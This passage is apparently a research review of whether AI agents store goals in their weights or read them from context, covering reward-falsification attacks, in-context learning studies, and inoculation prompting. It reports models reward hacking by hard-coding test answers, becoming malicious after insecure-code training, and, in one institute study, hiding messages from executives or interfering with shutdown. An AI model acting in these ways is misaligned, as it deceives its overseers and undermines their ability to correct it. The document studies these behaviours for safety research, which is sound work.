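This experiment comes close to Hubinger's test, but Sasnauskas and colleagues scored the agent only on the true reward, not on the false one. The attacker also aimed only to lower that score, not to set a particular new goal. We therefore can't tell whether the agent pursued the false reward or was merely confused by it, the same ambiguity as in the two-tile task. The training differed too, because this agent learned from examples of the best action, whereas Hubinger's would learn from reward.

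Agents can infer their goals from the same signal by different rules. Sasnauskas and colleagues trained the agent further while attackers falsified its rewards, always using the truly best arm as the training target. Against attackers trained to defeat this new agent, its regret was 24.2, while the original agent's regret against the same attackers was 63.6. The new agent had learned to treat an observed reward as fallible evidence about which arm is best. But this did not help when the changes to each arm's reward were random, where its regret was 38.7, about the same as the original agent's 37.2.

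### Rewards in a language model's context

Language models can also receive rewards as part of their input. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of their earlier answers to a problem, with a numerical reward for each, and asked for another answer. The answers improved as the list grew. Song and colleagues concluded that the models were optimizing the reward, much as in reinforcement learning.

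The improvement alone doesn't establish this, because the earlier answers might help regardless of the rewards shown with them. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested that possibility in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* by altering the rewards. In one experiment, they gave six small or medium-sized models programming problems, with the share of tests passed as the reward. Each prompt contained five earlier attempts. The researchers kept these fixed and showed them with true rewards, random rewards or flipped rewards, which gave the worst attempt the highest number.

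The experiment covered 360 combinations of a problem and a model. In 213 of them, the model did no better when it saw attempts with their true rewards than when it saw no attempts. In 133, it did better, but random or flipped rewards worked at least as well. The true rewards beat both alternatives in only 14. This count may understate the effect of the rewards, since ties count against them and easy problems can produce ties.

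Kwon and colleagues did detect an effect with a more sensitive measure, which was how often one model, Qwen-3.5-9B, reproduced the best attempt on its list. The model reproduced that attempt in 3.0% of samples when it carried its true reward and in 1.6% when the reward was flipped, so the reward influenced the model in the expected direction. Moving the same attempt to the end of the list had a larger effect, raising the rate to 13.2%.

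These models go on writing working programs when the rewards favour broken ones, which suggests a stored goal by Hubinger's criterion. A simpler explanation is that they infer the goal from the prompt, which states the programming problem, and so gain little by inferring it from the rewards. In the bandit tasks, by contrast, only the reward distinguishes a good arm from a bad one, and there the false rewards had a large effect. The two studies used very different networks, so the comparison is only suggestive. A better test for language models would use tasks in which the model can learn what to do only from the reward.

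The results also may not extend to very large models or to models trained specifically to learn from rewards in context, because Kwon and colleagues tested neither.

### Goals given as inputs

Some agents observe a description of their goal but not their reward. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, trained agents in XLand, a large collection of three-dimensional games in which players move around and handle objects. An agent's inputs include a view of its surroundings and its goal, such as holding a purple sphere while near a yellow one. Training rewards the agent for every moment the goal is met, but the agent doesn't observe this reward.

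The final agent earned some reward in every solvable test game, although it had not trained on any of them. Because the goals differed and the weights stayed the same, the agent must have taken its goals from the descriptions. It could also choose between goals. In one game, any of three arrangements of objects earned a reward. The agent first set out to put a black pyramid on an orange floor, but when it saw a yellow sphere, it took the pyramid to it instead, which also met the goal.

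The agent can't see its reward, so it has to judge whether it has succeeded from what it does see. Stooke and colleagues mapped the activity of the part of the network that handles goals, and labelled one region of the map as showing whether the agent "thinks it is in a rewarding state". After the agent had brought the pyramid to the sphere, the overall pattern of activity was very similar to the pattern in another game, where it had improvised a ramp to reach an object on a higher floor. This suggests that the network has a representation of success that applies to different goals.

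The evidence comes from a few illustrated games, and a third game fits less well. In that game, the agent rearranged three cubes for most of a minute until they happened to meet the goal. It then left them alone, even though its internal activity did not look like that of an agent that had succeeded.

XLand agents also rely heavily on what their weights store. Every goal combines relations from a fixed set, such as being near, holding or seeing something, with objects from a limited range. An agent can follow a new combination only if its weights already store what each relation means. A goal with a new relation would be a harder test, like showing the grid-world agent a purple sign for the first time.

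Designers can also store the reward itself in a learned model. In *Value Internalization* (2024), a separate model learned to predict the rewards that a caregiver gave an agent, and the agent later trained on these predictions alone. When the model had learned from only a twelfth of the usual data, the agent earned high predicted rewards but often failed to reach the caregiver's goal. In one example, it moved in loops and never reached the green square that was its goal. Without the caregiver's rewards, the agent had no signal to correct the error.

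### Following a misleading partner

An agent may receive several signals that all reveal its goal. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed at random between episodes. It gained a point for each correct sphere and lost a point for each wrong one. In training, a partner bot that knew the order was often present but sometimes disappeared partway through an episode. The agent learned to follow the bot and to remember the route once the bot had gone.

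Shah and colleagues then replaced the bot with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent still followed it, repeatedly losing points, and scored far worse than a policy that acted at random. Its inputs included its past reward, so it could have detected the problem. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the agent, confirms that it observed its own reward, a feature borrowed from the meta-reinforcement learning agents of 2016.

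The agent had to rely on its inputs because the order was random. With five spheres, two of the 24 possible circular orders earn points, so an agent that always used the same order would be right one time in twelve. The agent could learn the correct order from the partner or from its own gains and losses. Following the partner is quicker and avoids losing points on wrong spheres. Because the partner was almost always right in training, the agent had little reason to check it against the reward.

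Training may even have taught the agent to respond to a penalty by following its partner more closely. While a reliable partner was present, a lost point usually meant that the agent had strayed from the partner's route, so this was the best response. An agent that learned this rule would keep following a misleading partner despite the penalties. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it fits an episode that Bhoopchand and colleagues illustrate. The partner demonstrated a correct route for the first half and then switched to an incorrect one, and the agent followed it. The agent did this even though it had already earned points on the correct route and, in other episodes, could continue a route alone after the partner vanished.

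Bhoopchand and colleagues also found a unit in the agent's network that was active whenever the agent was inside a sphere, whether it had gained or lost a point. Other units may well have encoded the reward, so this doesn't show that the network ignored it.

The agent's design allowed it to learn from reward. In a simpler version of the training, with four spheres in a small, flat world, the agent first learned to follow the partner and then to remember the route. Eventually it found the order of the spheres by experimenting on its own, which it could hardly have done without using its reward. Shah and colleagues tested an agent from a different version, in which the worlds became larger and more difficult as the agent improved. When Bhoopchand and colleagues increased only the size of the world in this way, the agent kept relying on the partner and never began to experiment on its own.

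The agent therefore inferred its goal from the partner, and its reward had little visible influence while the partner was present. Changing only the partner would have revealed this inference, but an experimenter who changed only the reward might have concluded that the goal was stored in the agent's weights.

Both papers suggest training such agents with a wider range of partners, including unreliable ones, though neither study tried this with the sphere-visiting agent. Changing the order between episodes gave the agent a reason to read some signal. It would have a reason to check the partner against the reward only if training included episodes in which the two disagree.

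## When training stores information and when it leaves it in the context

The agent that followed a misleading partner had two sources of information about its goal. They almost always agreed in training, and the agent learned to rely on one of them. The information in a network's context and in its weights can also agree throughout training. Researchers have studied this case mostly in networks that label images. These networks pursue no goals, but an experimenter can work out exactly which answers could have come from the weights and which could have come only from the context.

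### Two sources for the same label

*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) introduced the experiment that many later studies copy. It used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. A transformer received eight pictures, each followed by a numeric label, and then a ninth picture, the *query*. The researchers trained it to predict the query's label, and each character kept the same label throughout training.

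In *bursty* sequences, the query's character appeared three times among the eight pictures. A second character also appeared three times, so the network could not succeed by repeating the most common label. It could either copy the label from a matching picture (in-context learning) or memorize each character's label (in-weights learning).

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) uses a shorter version with two labelled pictures, which is easier to work through by hand. Suppose character A always has the label 24 in training and character B always has 25. The network receives A, 24, B, 25 and then a new drawing of A. To copy the label, it scores how similar the new drawing is to each earlier picture and converts the scores into shares, where a score of s gets a share proportional to eˢ. If A scores 4 and B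 scores 0, the shares are 0.98 and 0.02, so the network predicts 24 with probability 0.98.

A network that has memorized the labels also predicts 24, whatever the earlier pictures show. A third, hybrid strategy is to recall A's label but restrict the prediction to labels that appear in the context. All three strategies succeed in training, and telling them apart takes several tests.

| Test | Context, then query | Copying | Recalling | Recalling among the labels shown |
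|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training sequence | A 24, B 25, then A | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Reassigned labels | A 0, B 1, then A | 0 | 24 | Guesses 0 or 1 |
| No useful example | C 7, D 31, then A | Guesses 7 or 31 | 24 | Guesses 7 or 31 |
| Swapped labels | A 25, B 24, then A | 25 | 24 | 24 |
| Label beside the wrong picture | C 24, D 31, then A | Guesses 24 or 31 | 24 | 24 |

Stephanie Chan and colleagues used only two of the tests, the one with reassigned labels and the one with no useful example. In the first, they usually showed characters that were absent from training and compared only the network's scores for 0 and 1, so guessing would be right half the time. In the second, the network had to choose among all the labels, so guessing would usually be right once in 1,600 attempts. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, a 2026 paper, applies both tests to pairs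 of symbols. Its context test uses rare symbols, and its weights test uses common symbols whose pairing is missing from the context.

### Rare and clustered, or common and repeated

When Stephanie Chan and colleagues made more of the training sequences bursty, the network became better at copying from the context and worse at recalling labels. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect, and so did flipping and rotating the pictures to make 12,800 characters. Copying emerged only when the data were bursty and had many characters. It became stronger when each character had several possible labels, or when the drawings of a character varied more. The researchers were surprised that varied drawings helped, because variation also makes matching harder, but it evidently hindered memorizing more.

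Word frequencies in natural language roughly follow a Zipf distribution, in which the item at rank x appears with probability proportional to 1/x^α, with α close to 1. With 12,800 characters and α = 1, the most common character makes up about 10% of draws and the top ten about 29%, while the middle-ranked character appears about once in 64,000 draws. A transformer trained on such data memorized the ten most common characters and could still learn new ones from the context. When trained on a uniform distribution, it only copied from the context, and it lost that ability when the distribution was strongly skewed.

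The type of network also matters. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time into a fixed-size memory, never learned to copy when trained on the same data. *An all-transistor physical-learning transformer can be trained to perform in-context learning*, a 2026 paper, reports that a transformer designed as a transistor circuit shows the same transition on a related task, where training with 10 classes favors memorizing and training with 100 favors copying.

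Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, offer a mathematical explanation. Their model contains one predictor that uses only the query and another that uses only the labels in the context. For each input, a gate selects the predictor with the lower expected error. The context predictor's error has a floor, because irrelevant labels always receive some share of the prediction, like the 0.02 in the example above. The other predictor keeps improving as the same query recurs. With C possible labels and N earlier sightings of the query, the best achievable error exceeds its minimum by about

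((C − 1) / 2) × (ln N) / N.

Suppose there are two possible labels, each query has one correct label, and the context predictor's error cannot fall below 0.03. The formula then gives an error of 0.03 at about 71 sightings, and memorizing is better after that. A query that appears once in 100 sequences reaches that point after 7,100 sequences, and one that appears once in 100,000 reaches it after 7.1 million. Between 7,100 and 7.1 million sequences, a single network would recall the common query's label from its weights and copy the rare query's label from the context.

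Transformers trained on similar data behaved much as the model predicts. They stopped using the context sooner for common classes than for rare ones, and they kept using it when the inputs were noisy enough to make memorizing difficult.

Bryan Chan and colleagues also ran the swapped-label test in ordinary language, using a small language model, Gemini Nano 1. They trained it further on eight questions about where people live, including one whose answer was that Kaitlyn lives in Kingston. They then stated in the prompt that she lives in Kjheergg, an invented city, and asked again. The original model always gave the city in the prompt, while the retrained model sometimes gave the memorized one. With only eight facts, the test was very small.

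### Learning from context can fade

The gate model predicts that a network will eventually stop using the context wherever memorizing gives a lower error. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found that a network can stop using the context even when copying from it is enough to solve the whole task. They made every training sequence bursty and trained for up to 50 million steps, a hundred times as long as the 2022 study. Accuracy with reassigned labels rose and then declined, but the training loss kept falling, so the loss alone would not have revealed the decline.

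Deeper networks were no more resistant to the decline. More characters or a moderately skewed distribution delayed it, and a penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it for as long as the researchers trained the network, though the network then memorized little. The decline also occurred when they replaced the pictures with the numerical codes that the language model LLaMA stores for words, but they did not test a full language model.

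Singh and colleagues suggested in 2023 that training favors memorizing over copying because copying relies on imperfect matches. The copying network in the example gives the correct answer, but training still penalizes it for the 0.02 probability it assigns to the wrong label, and memorizing can reduce that penalty.

In 2025, Singh and colleagues found that the network ends up with a hybrid strategy, in which it recalls the label from its weights but rarely gives it unless the label also appears in the context. They trained a two-layer transformer on 12,800 characters. On swapped labels, it first gave the label in the context and much later the memorized one, which looks like a change from copying to recalling. But when the correct label was missing from the context, the trained network was right only 0.08% of the time, against 0.008% for guessing. When the correct label was paired with the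 wrong picture, the network chose it over the other label 98.7% of the time. Only the hybrid strategy fits these results. The two original tests cannot detect it, because a hybrid network does little better than chance on both.

This hybrid resembles the grid-world agent that stores four goals and uses the sign to select one. The context narrows the options, and the weights determine the choice among them.

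Copying and the hybrid strategy also share the network's second layer, which picks out a label in the context and passes it to the output. What the first layer does changes during training. Early on, it attaches information about each picture to the label that follows, so that the second layer can match the query with a picture. Later, it processes each label on its own, and the second layer matches the query with the label directly. When the researchers trained a network on sequences with constantly changing labels, where only copying could work, it learned very slowly. It learned quickly when they gave it the second layer of a network that was using the hybrid strategy at the end of training. Learning to memorize may therefore help copying emerge before displacing it.

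Copying persisted when the context included a picture identical to the query. This supports the explanation based on imperfect matches, since an exact match removes most of the disadvantage of copying.

How a network is built can also affect whether it memorizes information or copies it from the context. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compares a standard twelve-layer transformer with one that applied the same four layers three times and one that grew from four layers to twelve by duplicating layers during training. On the Omniglot task with fixed labels, the looped and grown networks kept more of their ability to copy and memorized less than the standard one. When the labels changed in every sequence, all three reached nearly 100%. The standard network could therefore copy, but relied on copying less when it could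 also memorize.

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, propose a more general reason for the fading. In their task, each sequence contains points scattered around a line (or its equivalent in more dimensions), and the learner has to predict the next point. The slopes in training come from a limited set. The best strategy for the training data is to give each stored slope b a weight of

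exp(−Σ(y − bx)² / 2ε²),

where ε is the size of the noise, and to predict from the weighted average. Suppose the stored slopes are 0.5 and 2, ε is 0.2, and the context contains three points at x = 1, y = 1.4. For another point at x = 1, the memorizing strategy predicts 2.00, because 2 is the closer of the two slopes it knows. A general strategy that allows for any slope predicts 1.38.

Turnbull and Simon studied kernel machines, simple learners whose features are fixed in advance. As the amount of data grew, these learners first learned the average of the training slopes, then came close to the general strategy, and finally approached the memorizing one. The general strategy is roughly a simplified version of the memorizing one, so a learner passes through it on the way. This progression doesn't require competition between parts of a network, because a kernel machine has no such parts to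 develop. In transformers, Turnbull and Simon delayed memorization substantially by making the training slopes more like a sample from a bell curve, without increasing their number.

This explains the fading more simply than the Omniglot studies do, but the tasks differ. Memorizing has a clear advantage in the slope task, whereas either strategy gives the right label in the Omniglot task. In both tasks, a network that handles unfamiliar cases well halfway through training may handle them badly at the end.

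### Forgetting on purpose

If memorized information gradually displaces the context, regularly deleting the memorized information should keep the context in use. Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Dual Process Learning* with a transformer's embeddings, the lists of numbers that store what it has learned about each word. They wanted a network that could work out from "the gluck is wug" that "gluck" is a noun. To test for this, they gave words random embeddings, so that only the context could reveal their role.

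BERT-type language models had this ability early in training and then lost it completely. In sentences such as "The happy is dog", the models increasingly treated "happy" as an adjective because it usually is one, even though it was in a noun's position.

Anand and colleagues trained a network on an artificial language with 10,000 words and reset all the embeddings every 1,000 steps. The network then used the context even for common words and could handle words it had not been trained on, but it could no longer use memorized information. When they stopped the resets partway through training, the network memorized the common words and still used the context for rare and new ones. Changing how long the resets continued gave rough control over this balance. Penalizing large weights did not preserve the ability to handle new words.

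They also adapted the method to GPT-2, an older language model. During 2,000 steps of further training, they gave about 10% of the words random embeddings and restored the originals after each step. The model became much better at simple logical arguments containing unknown words. Such resets are possible because embeddings are known to store information about words. Nobody has identified a comparable location for an agent's goal, so a designer would not know what to reset.

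### Tying a behaviour to its prompt

Developers can also influence what training stores by changing the training prompts. They use *inoculation prompting* when the training data demonstrate an unwanted behaviour along with a useful skill. During training, they add a prompt that requests the unwanted behaviour, and they remove it before the model is used. They hope the model will learn to behave that way only when asked.

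Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinarily, the model picked up both habits. When every training example included the prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, but still often in capitals. When the examples instead included an equivalent prompt about capitals, it later answered in Spanish with ordinary capitalisation.

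Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. Suppose a model would give a Spanish answer with a probability of 0.01 without the prompt and 0.90 with it. Training pushes up the score of an answer in proportion to one minus its probability, so the push is 0.99 without the prompt and 0.10 with it. Consistent with this, a prompt that relied on an invented association worked only after the researchers had taught the model that association.

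In the same month, another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to *reward hacking*, getting a high score through a loophole instead of doing the task. They trained a small model, Qwen 2 7B, on programs that passed the one visible test by hard-coding its answer. When the training prompts asked for such programs, the trained model hacked less and solved more problems correctly. Unrelated instructions worked much worse, so the effect is not explained merely by the training prompt differing from the later prompt.

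Another of their experiments involved something like a proxy goal. They trained a model to score restaurant reviews, using data in which every review that mentioned ambience had a high score. When the training prompt included an instruction to rate such reviews higher, the model relied on this pattern much less after training. On test data with the pattern reversed, the best prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost because of the misleading training data.

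In four of five comparisons, prompts that elicited more of the behaviour before training also tended to inoculate better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth, which used Qwen 2, no prompt elicited any hacking before training, yet the prompts still helped. A prompt may therefore not need to elicit the behaviour at the start, perhaps because a model can learn to follow the prompt during training. The wording can also matter a great deal. In an experiment on flattery, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution were correct worked far better than telling it to "respond" as if it were.

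In *Countdown-Code*, a paper from March 2026, two Qwen models exploited a loophole nearly 100% of the time when given the training prompt and almost never without it. *Countdown-Code* describes the behaviour as conditioned on the prompt "rather than deeply internalized".

An early 2026 experiment on a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, had more mixed results. *Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”* describes reinforcement learning on 93 programming problems. Each problem had one test with an error in it, so a correct program failed that test and earned nothing. The prompt listed all the tests, so the model could hack them by writing the expected answers into its program and earn the full reward. After training, the experimenters changed the prompt and measured hacking on ten held-out problems.

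| Training prompt | Hacking after training |
|---|---|
| General: asks the model to hack, to help developers find weaknesses | About 50% |
| Specific: asks the model to write the test answers into the program | About 0% |

The experimenters think the specific prompt worked better because the model already hacked much more at the start of training, so it had less to learn from training. Across their runs, the models that learned the most hacking during training also tended to hack the most afterwards. But they also show six of their 95 runs, chosen because they break this pattern. In these runs, the model either learned a lot of hacking but did not hack later, or learned little but hacked often.

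The 50% figure is also less stable than it looks. At one learning rate, hacking after training fell to zero in one of the two runs with the general prompt but was much higher in the other, and the experimenters could not find out why. Every training problem was faulty, so the model learned nothing useful, and not training it at all would have been best. A specific prompt also requires developers to know the loophole in advance, in which case they could often detect and penalize the hacks instead.

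Later work in 2026 found further limits. *Inoculation Adapters* (June) reports that prompts often failed to elicit the unwanted trait, possibly because the models refused harmful requests. *Shifting the Gradient* (April) found that how strongly inoculation suppresses other traits in the same data depends on which parts of the text count towards the training loss. *Shallow Beliefs* (September) reports that teaching a model through invented documents, known as synthetic document finetuning, does not inoculate it against the wider misbehaviour that can follow reward hacking.

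An inoculated behaviour can also return without the original prompt. Tan and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, which tends to make them malicious in unrelated conversations. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples largely prevented this. But the prompt "You write insecure code" could still make the inoculated models malicious, even though it never appeared in training and does not ask for malice. The stored rule therefore doesn't depend only on the exact words of the training prompt, and a test with only the default prompt would have missed this.

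### From labels to goals

Some of these findings should apply to goals, since a constant goal is like a common label and a varying goal is like a label that changes in every sequence. A language-model assistant gets a different request in almost every conversation, which favours inferring the goal from the request. But if nearly all its programming tasks reward passing the tests, "make the tests pass" is a good candidate for storage in the weights. The balance between storing goals and inferring them may also shift as training continues, even if the shift isn't visible in the reward.

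An experiment closer to the Omniglot task would give the grid-world agent two ways to know its target. Suppose the designers build 1,600 grids with different patterns of walls and assign each pattern a fixed colour. During training, the sign always shows that colour, so the agent can either read the sign or recognize the grid. The designers could then test which one it relies on by showing blue on the sign in a grid that has always been red. Covering the sign would not be enough, because a hybrid agent might remember that the grid is red but set off only when some sign is visible, which would make it look like an agent that reads signs. The designers would also need to repeat the tests throughout training and with several random seeds.

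Even a clear result would not show whether the agent had stored a goal or a fact. After its further training, Gemini Nano sometimes answered "Kingston" when the prompt contained "Kjheergg", but its goal may always have been to give the right answer, and training may have changed only its information about Kaitlyn. Similarly, an agent that heads for red under a blue sign may want to reach the tile the designers chose and trust its memory more than the sign. The maze-solving mouse raised the same question of belief or desire, and the same kind of test would help. The designers could train the agent to avoid the matching tile whenever a bell rings, then ring the bell under a blue sign. If the agent has stored only a fact about the grid, it should avoid red.

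Predicting a label also takes a single step, and training supplies the correct answer every time. An agent has to reach its target from different starting points and around new obstacles, and it learns only from the outcomes of its own actions. The explanation for fading may not apply to agents either. An agent that always takes the most probable action loses nothing when a wrong option has a probability of 0.02, so training may give it less reason to store information in its weights instead of reading it from the context.

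Inoculation experiments have a similar gap between behaviour and objective. If the model stops hacking when the prompt is removed, it was hacking in response to the prompt. If it continues, as it did about half the time in the Llama experiment, it may have stored a habit of writing answers into programs, or it may be pursuing a passing score by any means it can find. The second explanation is more likely if the model switches to another loophole when the first is closed, and stops hacking when a pass is guaranteed. A model might also hack because it believes its grader rewards hacking, and checking this requires a test of its beliefs.

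Some developers want the model to take its standard of success from the context. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, a paper from August 2026, describes a method that labels each training task with a description of its evaluation. Because the evaluation varies between tasks, reading the label helps the model succeed, just as reading a sign that changes helps the grid-world agent. The developers hope that the model will later respond correctly to the description of a stricter evaluation than any they could practically use in training. That description would be new to the model, as the first purple sign was to the agent, and the paper offers only two small proof-of-concept experiments.

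## Changing the instructions and surroundings of language-model agents

A language-model agent gets its task in words. The developer writes a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions at the start of the input, and the user adds requests. As the agent works, its input also fills with files, web pages, error messages and a record of its own earlier steps. The sign in the grid world was a patch of colour in one known place, but for this agent almost any sentence in the input could serve as a sign.

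The model's weights also contribute to the agent's goals. Developers first train the model to predict human writing, in which people pursue goals such as money, privacy and safety, and then train it further to be helpful and avoid harm. If a user asks the agent to tidy a customer database, it may act on the request, on a trained reluctance to expose personal data, and on a comment in one of the files about leaving the third column alone. Its final edits won't show how much each of these influenced it.

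### Crossing the prompt with a preference

Experimenters can't switch off what training has stored, but they can write prompts that agree or disagree with it. Suppose they suspect that training has left a model with a preference for goal X. They choose another goal, Y, that calls for different actions, then tell the model to pursue X in half the runs and Y in the other half. If the model takes its goal entirely from the prompt, and X and Y are equally easy, it should comply equally often in both halves. If it has a stored preference for X, it should comply more often when told to pursue X.

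A simple model makes the comparison exact. Let a be the pull of the instruction and b the preference for X, both in log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of complying divided by the probability of not complying). The log-odds of complying are then

a + b if the prompt asks for X, and a − b if it asks for Y.

Suppose the agent complies 98% of the time when instructed to choose X and 80% when instructed to choose Y. The log-odds are 3.89 and 1.39, so a is 2.64 and b is 1.25. With no instruction, the agent should choose X about 78% of the time, which the experimenter can check.

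The same preference can be hard to detect in a very obedient agent. If b is still 1.25 but a is 6, the agent complies 99.9% of the time for X and 99.1% for Y, a difference too small to notice in ten runs. Many experimenters therefore add *pressure*, text in the surroundings that argues for the other goal. If pressure lowers the log-odds of compliance by 4 in both directions, compliance falls to 96% for X and 68% for Y. But stronger arguments for X than for Y would produce the same asymmetry in an agent with no preference, so the pressure has to be equally strong both ways.

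In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested very simple goals by giving six models writing tasks with two contradictory constraints, such as answering only in English and answering only in French. One constraint was in the system prompt, which should take priority, and the other was in the user's message. Each constraint had priority in half the prompts. The models usually followed a constraint given alone, but in conflicts they satisfied only the higher-priority one in 10% to 46% of answers, depending on the model. A model that always wrote in English regardless of priority would have scored 50%, so the models must often have followed the user or satisfied neither constraint. They also favoured certain constraints whichever one had priority, as a model with a stored preference would. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old.

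A larger experiment by the UK AI Security Institute measured changes in behaviour instead of raw rates. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, explain why with the example of a model that rarely interferes with its own shutdown. The low rate could mean that the model cares little about surviving, or that it avoids interfering with procedures people have set up. Comparing how often it interferes when this would change the outcome with how often it does so when it wouldn't gives more direct evidence about self-preservation.

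Järviniemi and colleagues independently varied 12 features of the prompt and surroundings in 11 simulated workplaces, using 23 models. They recorded actions that people would disapprove of, such as hiding a message from a chief executive. The largest influences included a goal stated in the system prompt and a conflict between the model's goal and what the humans wanted. Instructions to act independently, or to avoid misaligned behaviour, also had large effects. All of these are text in the input, so the misbehaviour depended heavily on the input. Features that should matter to an agent pursuing a goal, such as whether a person would review its actions, together explained about as much of the variation in misbehaviour as features that shouldn't matter, such as the date.

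### A language model in a grid world

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested GPT-OSS-20B in a much simpler setting. The model was given a grid as text, with # for a wall, A for its own position and G for the goal, and told to reach G in as few steps as possible. The researchers compared each move with the *optimal policy*, the set of moves that lie on a shortest route. They used 300 grids of five sizes and six wall densities, with ten attempts at each.

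The model made an optimal move 97% of the time in 7-by-7 grids and 79% in 15-by-15 grids. It was always right in grids without inner walls and right 67% of the time in the most maze-like ones. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. An agent with a habit of heading for the top right would have done worse when the researchers rotated the grid. This model's errors depended on the route's difficulty rather than its direction, so they look like limits of skill.

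The researchers then trained probes to read the contents of each cell from the model's activations before it began to reason. A two-layer probe identified about 70% of cells correctly, and its best guess at the goal's position was less than two steps off on average, even in the largest grids. They used these decoded maps to test whether the model's mistakes were consistent with its internal representation of the grid. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. The researchers attribute many failures to an imprecise internal map rather than a missing goal.

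Another result weakens that inference. Depending on grid size, 61% to 87% of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the real one, so the model evidently had better information than the probe recovered. Some of the 58% is probably also coincidence, because two of the four directions are often optimal in open space and an inaccurate map will make some bad moves look good.

Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves from its activations. It got the first move right 66% of the time using activations recorded after the model had reasoned, compared with 42% using those from before and 25% for guessing. For sequences of five or more moves, the activations from before reasoning were more informative, though the probe got all of the first five moves right only 7% of the time. Reasoning seems to strengthen the model's representation of its next move and weaken that of its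 longer plan. The accuracy of the decoded map also fell from 75% to 60% after reasoning.

To check whether the model used this information, the researchers replaced activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere. Replacing the activations at a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 trials. The move changed only when they replaced the activations at all layers at once. Doing that at the grid's symbols is nearly the same as showing the model the other grid.

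None of these tests varied the goal. Every prompt instructed the model to reach G, so moving G changed only the target's location, as moving the cheese did in the mazes. Like the Sokoban probes, these probes can't detect a goal that never varies. Prompting the model to stop beside G, or to avoid it, would show whether the model takes its goal from the instruction or habitually walks to whatever looks like a finish.

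### The useless key

Three of the grids came closer to a conflict between goals. In the first, a locked door blocked the way to G, and the model fetched the key and opened the door every time. The second grid kept the key but had no door, so the key had no use. The model still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. The third grid had two equally short routes with a key on one, and the model collected the key in 67% of attempts.

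The researchers conjecture that the prompted goal competes with associations from training, such as the link between keys and progress in games. If so, that link is a small proxy goal stored in the weights, and the prompt doesn't fully suppress it.

The effect is modest. With the useless key present, 97% of the model's moves were still optimal, and only about 2% of all moves were both wasteful and towards the key. A random wrong move would also often be towards the key. For the third grid, the published results don't include how often the model takes the same route when there is no key on it, which is the natural comparison. The model also reached G slightly less often with the key present (71% against 75%), but with about 100 pairs of attempts, a gap of that size could easily be chance.

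The prompt could also explain why the model fetched the key. It described how to pick up keys and open doors, and told the model in bold type that it must get the key before it could open a door. A model whose only goal was to follow its instructions might fetch the key because the instructions emphasized it. The model might also move toward any unusual symbol on an otherwise plain grid. Changing the prompt would distinguish between these explanations.

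| Change to the grid with a useless key | If training links keys with progress | If the prompt's rules cause the pull | If any unusual symbol attracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the rules about keys and doors | Pull remains | Pull disappears | Pull remains |
| Keep the rules but call the key by an invented word | Pull weakens | Pull remains | Pull remains |
| Remove the rules and replace the key with a stone | Pull disappears | Pull disappears | Pull remains |

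The conjecture is plausible, but nobody seems to have run these variants. Evidence from other games doesn't suggest a strong general attraction to keys. In *GVGAI-LLM* (2025), a benchmark of text versions of video games, language models that came across keys, switches or portals often stood still. But those models also misjudged distances and lost track of which symbol was which, so they may have been too confused to act on any attraction.

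### Keeping a goal over a long task

Trading simulations test whether an agent keeps a prompted goal while a lot of other text accumulates. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models act as portfolio managers at a fictional firm. The system prompt asked for either maximum profit or minimum carbon emissions, and the two goals required different stocks. The agent then received emails and news stories containing arguments for the other goal, but no direct instruction to change. The researchers defined *goal drift* as any shift towards that other goal. They scored it by how far the share of the budget in stocks that suited the prompted goal fell below its level in a run without pressure. For example, a fall from 80% to 60% scores 0.2.

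When the prompt only stated the goal, agents drifted in both directions, but they drifted more when it asked for profit (scores from 0.51 to 0.93) than when it asked for low emissions (0.25 to 0.37). A trained preference for low emissions would produce this pattern. Arike and colleagues point out that it could also come from differences between the two sets of messages, which a language model had written.

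A more forceful prompt, telling the agent that profit (or low emissions) was its "one and only goal", greatly reduced the drift. It had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, which had drifted furthest from profit under the plain prompt. These models may have interpreted the plain prompt as a starting point that a worried pension fund could reasonably amend. In that case, some of the drift came from an inference about what the firm wanted, which the forceful prompt ruled out.

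In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily before returning to reducing emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept its prompted goal over more than 100,000 tokens (the words and pieces of words a model reads and writes). In 240 runs, it never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, though in the hardest conditions it was sometimes slow to sell stocks it had bought earlier. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 trading periods of pursuing the temporary goal.

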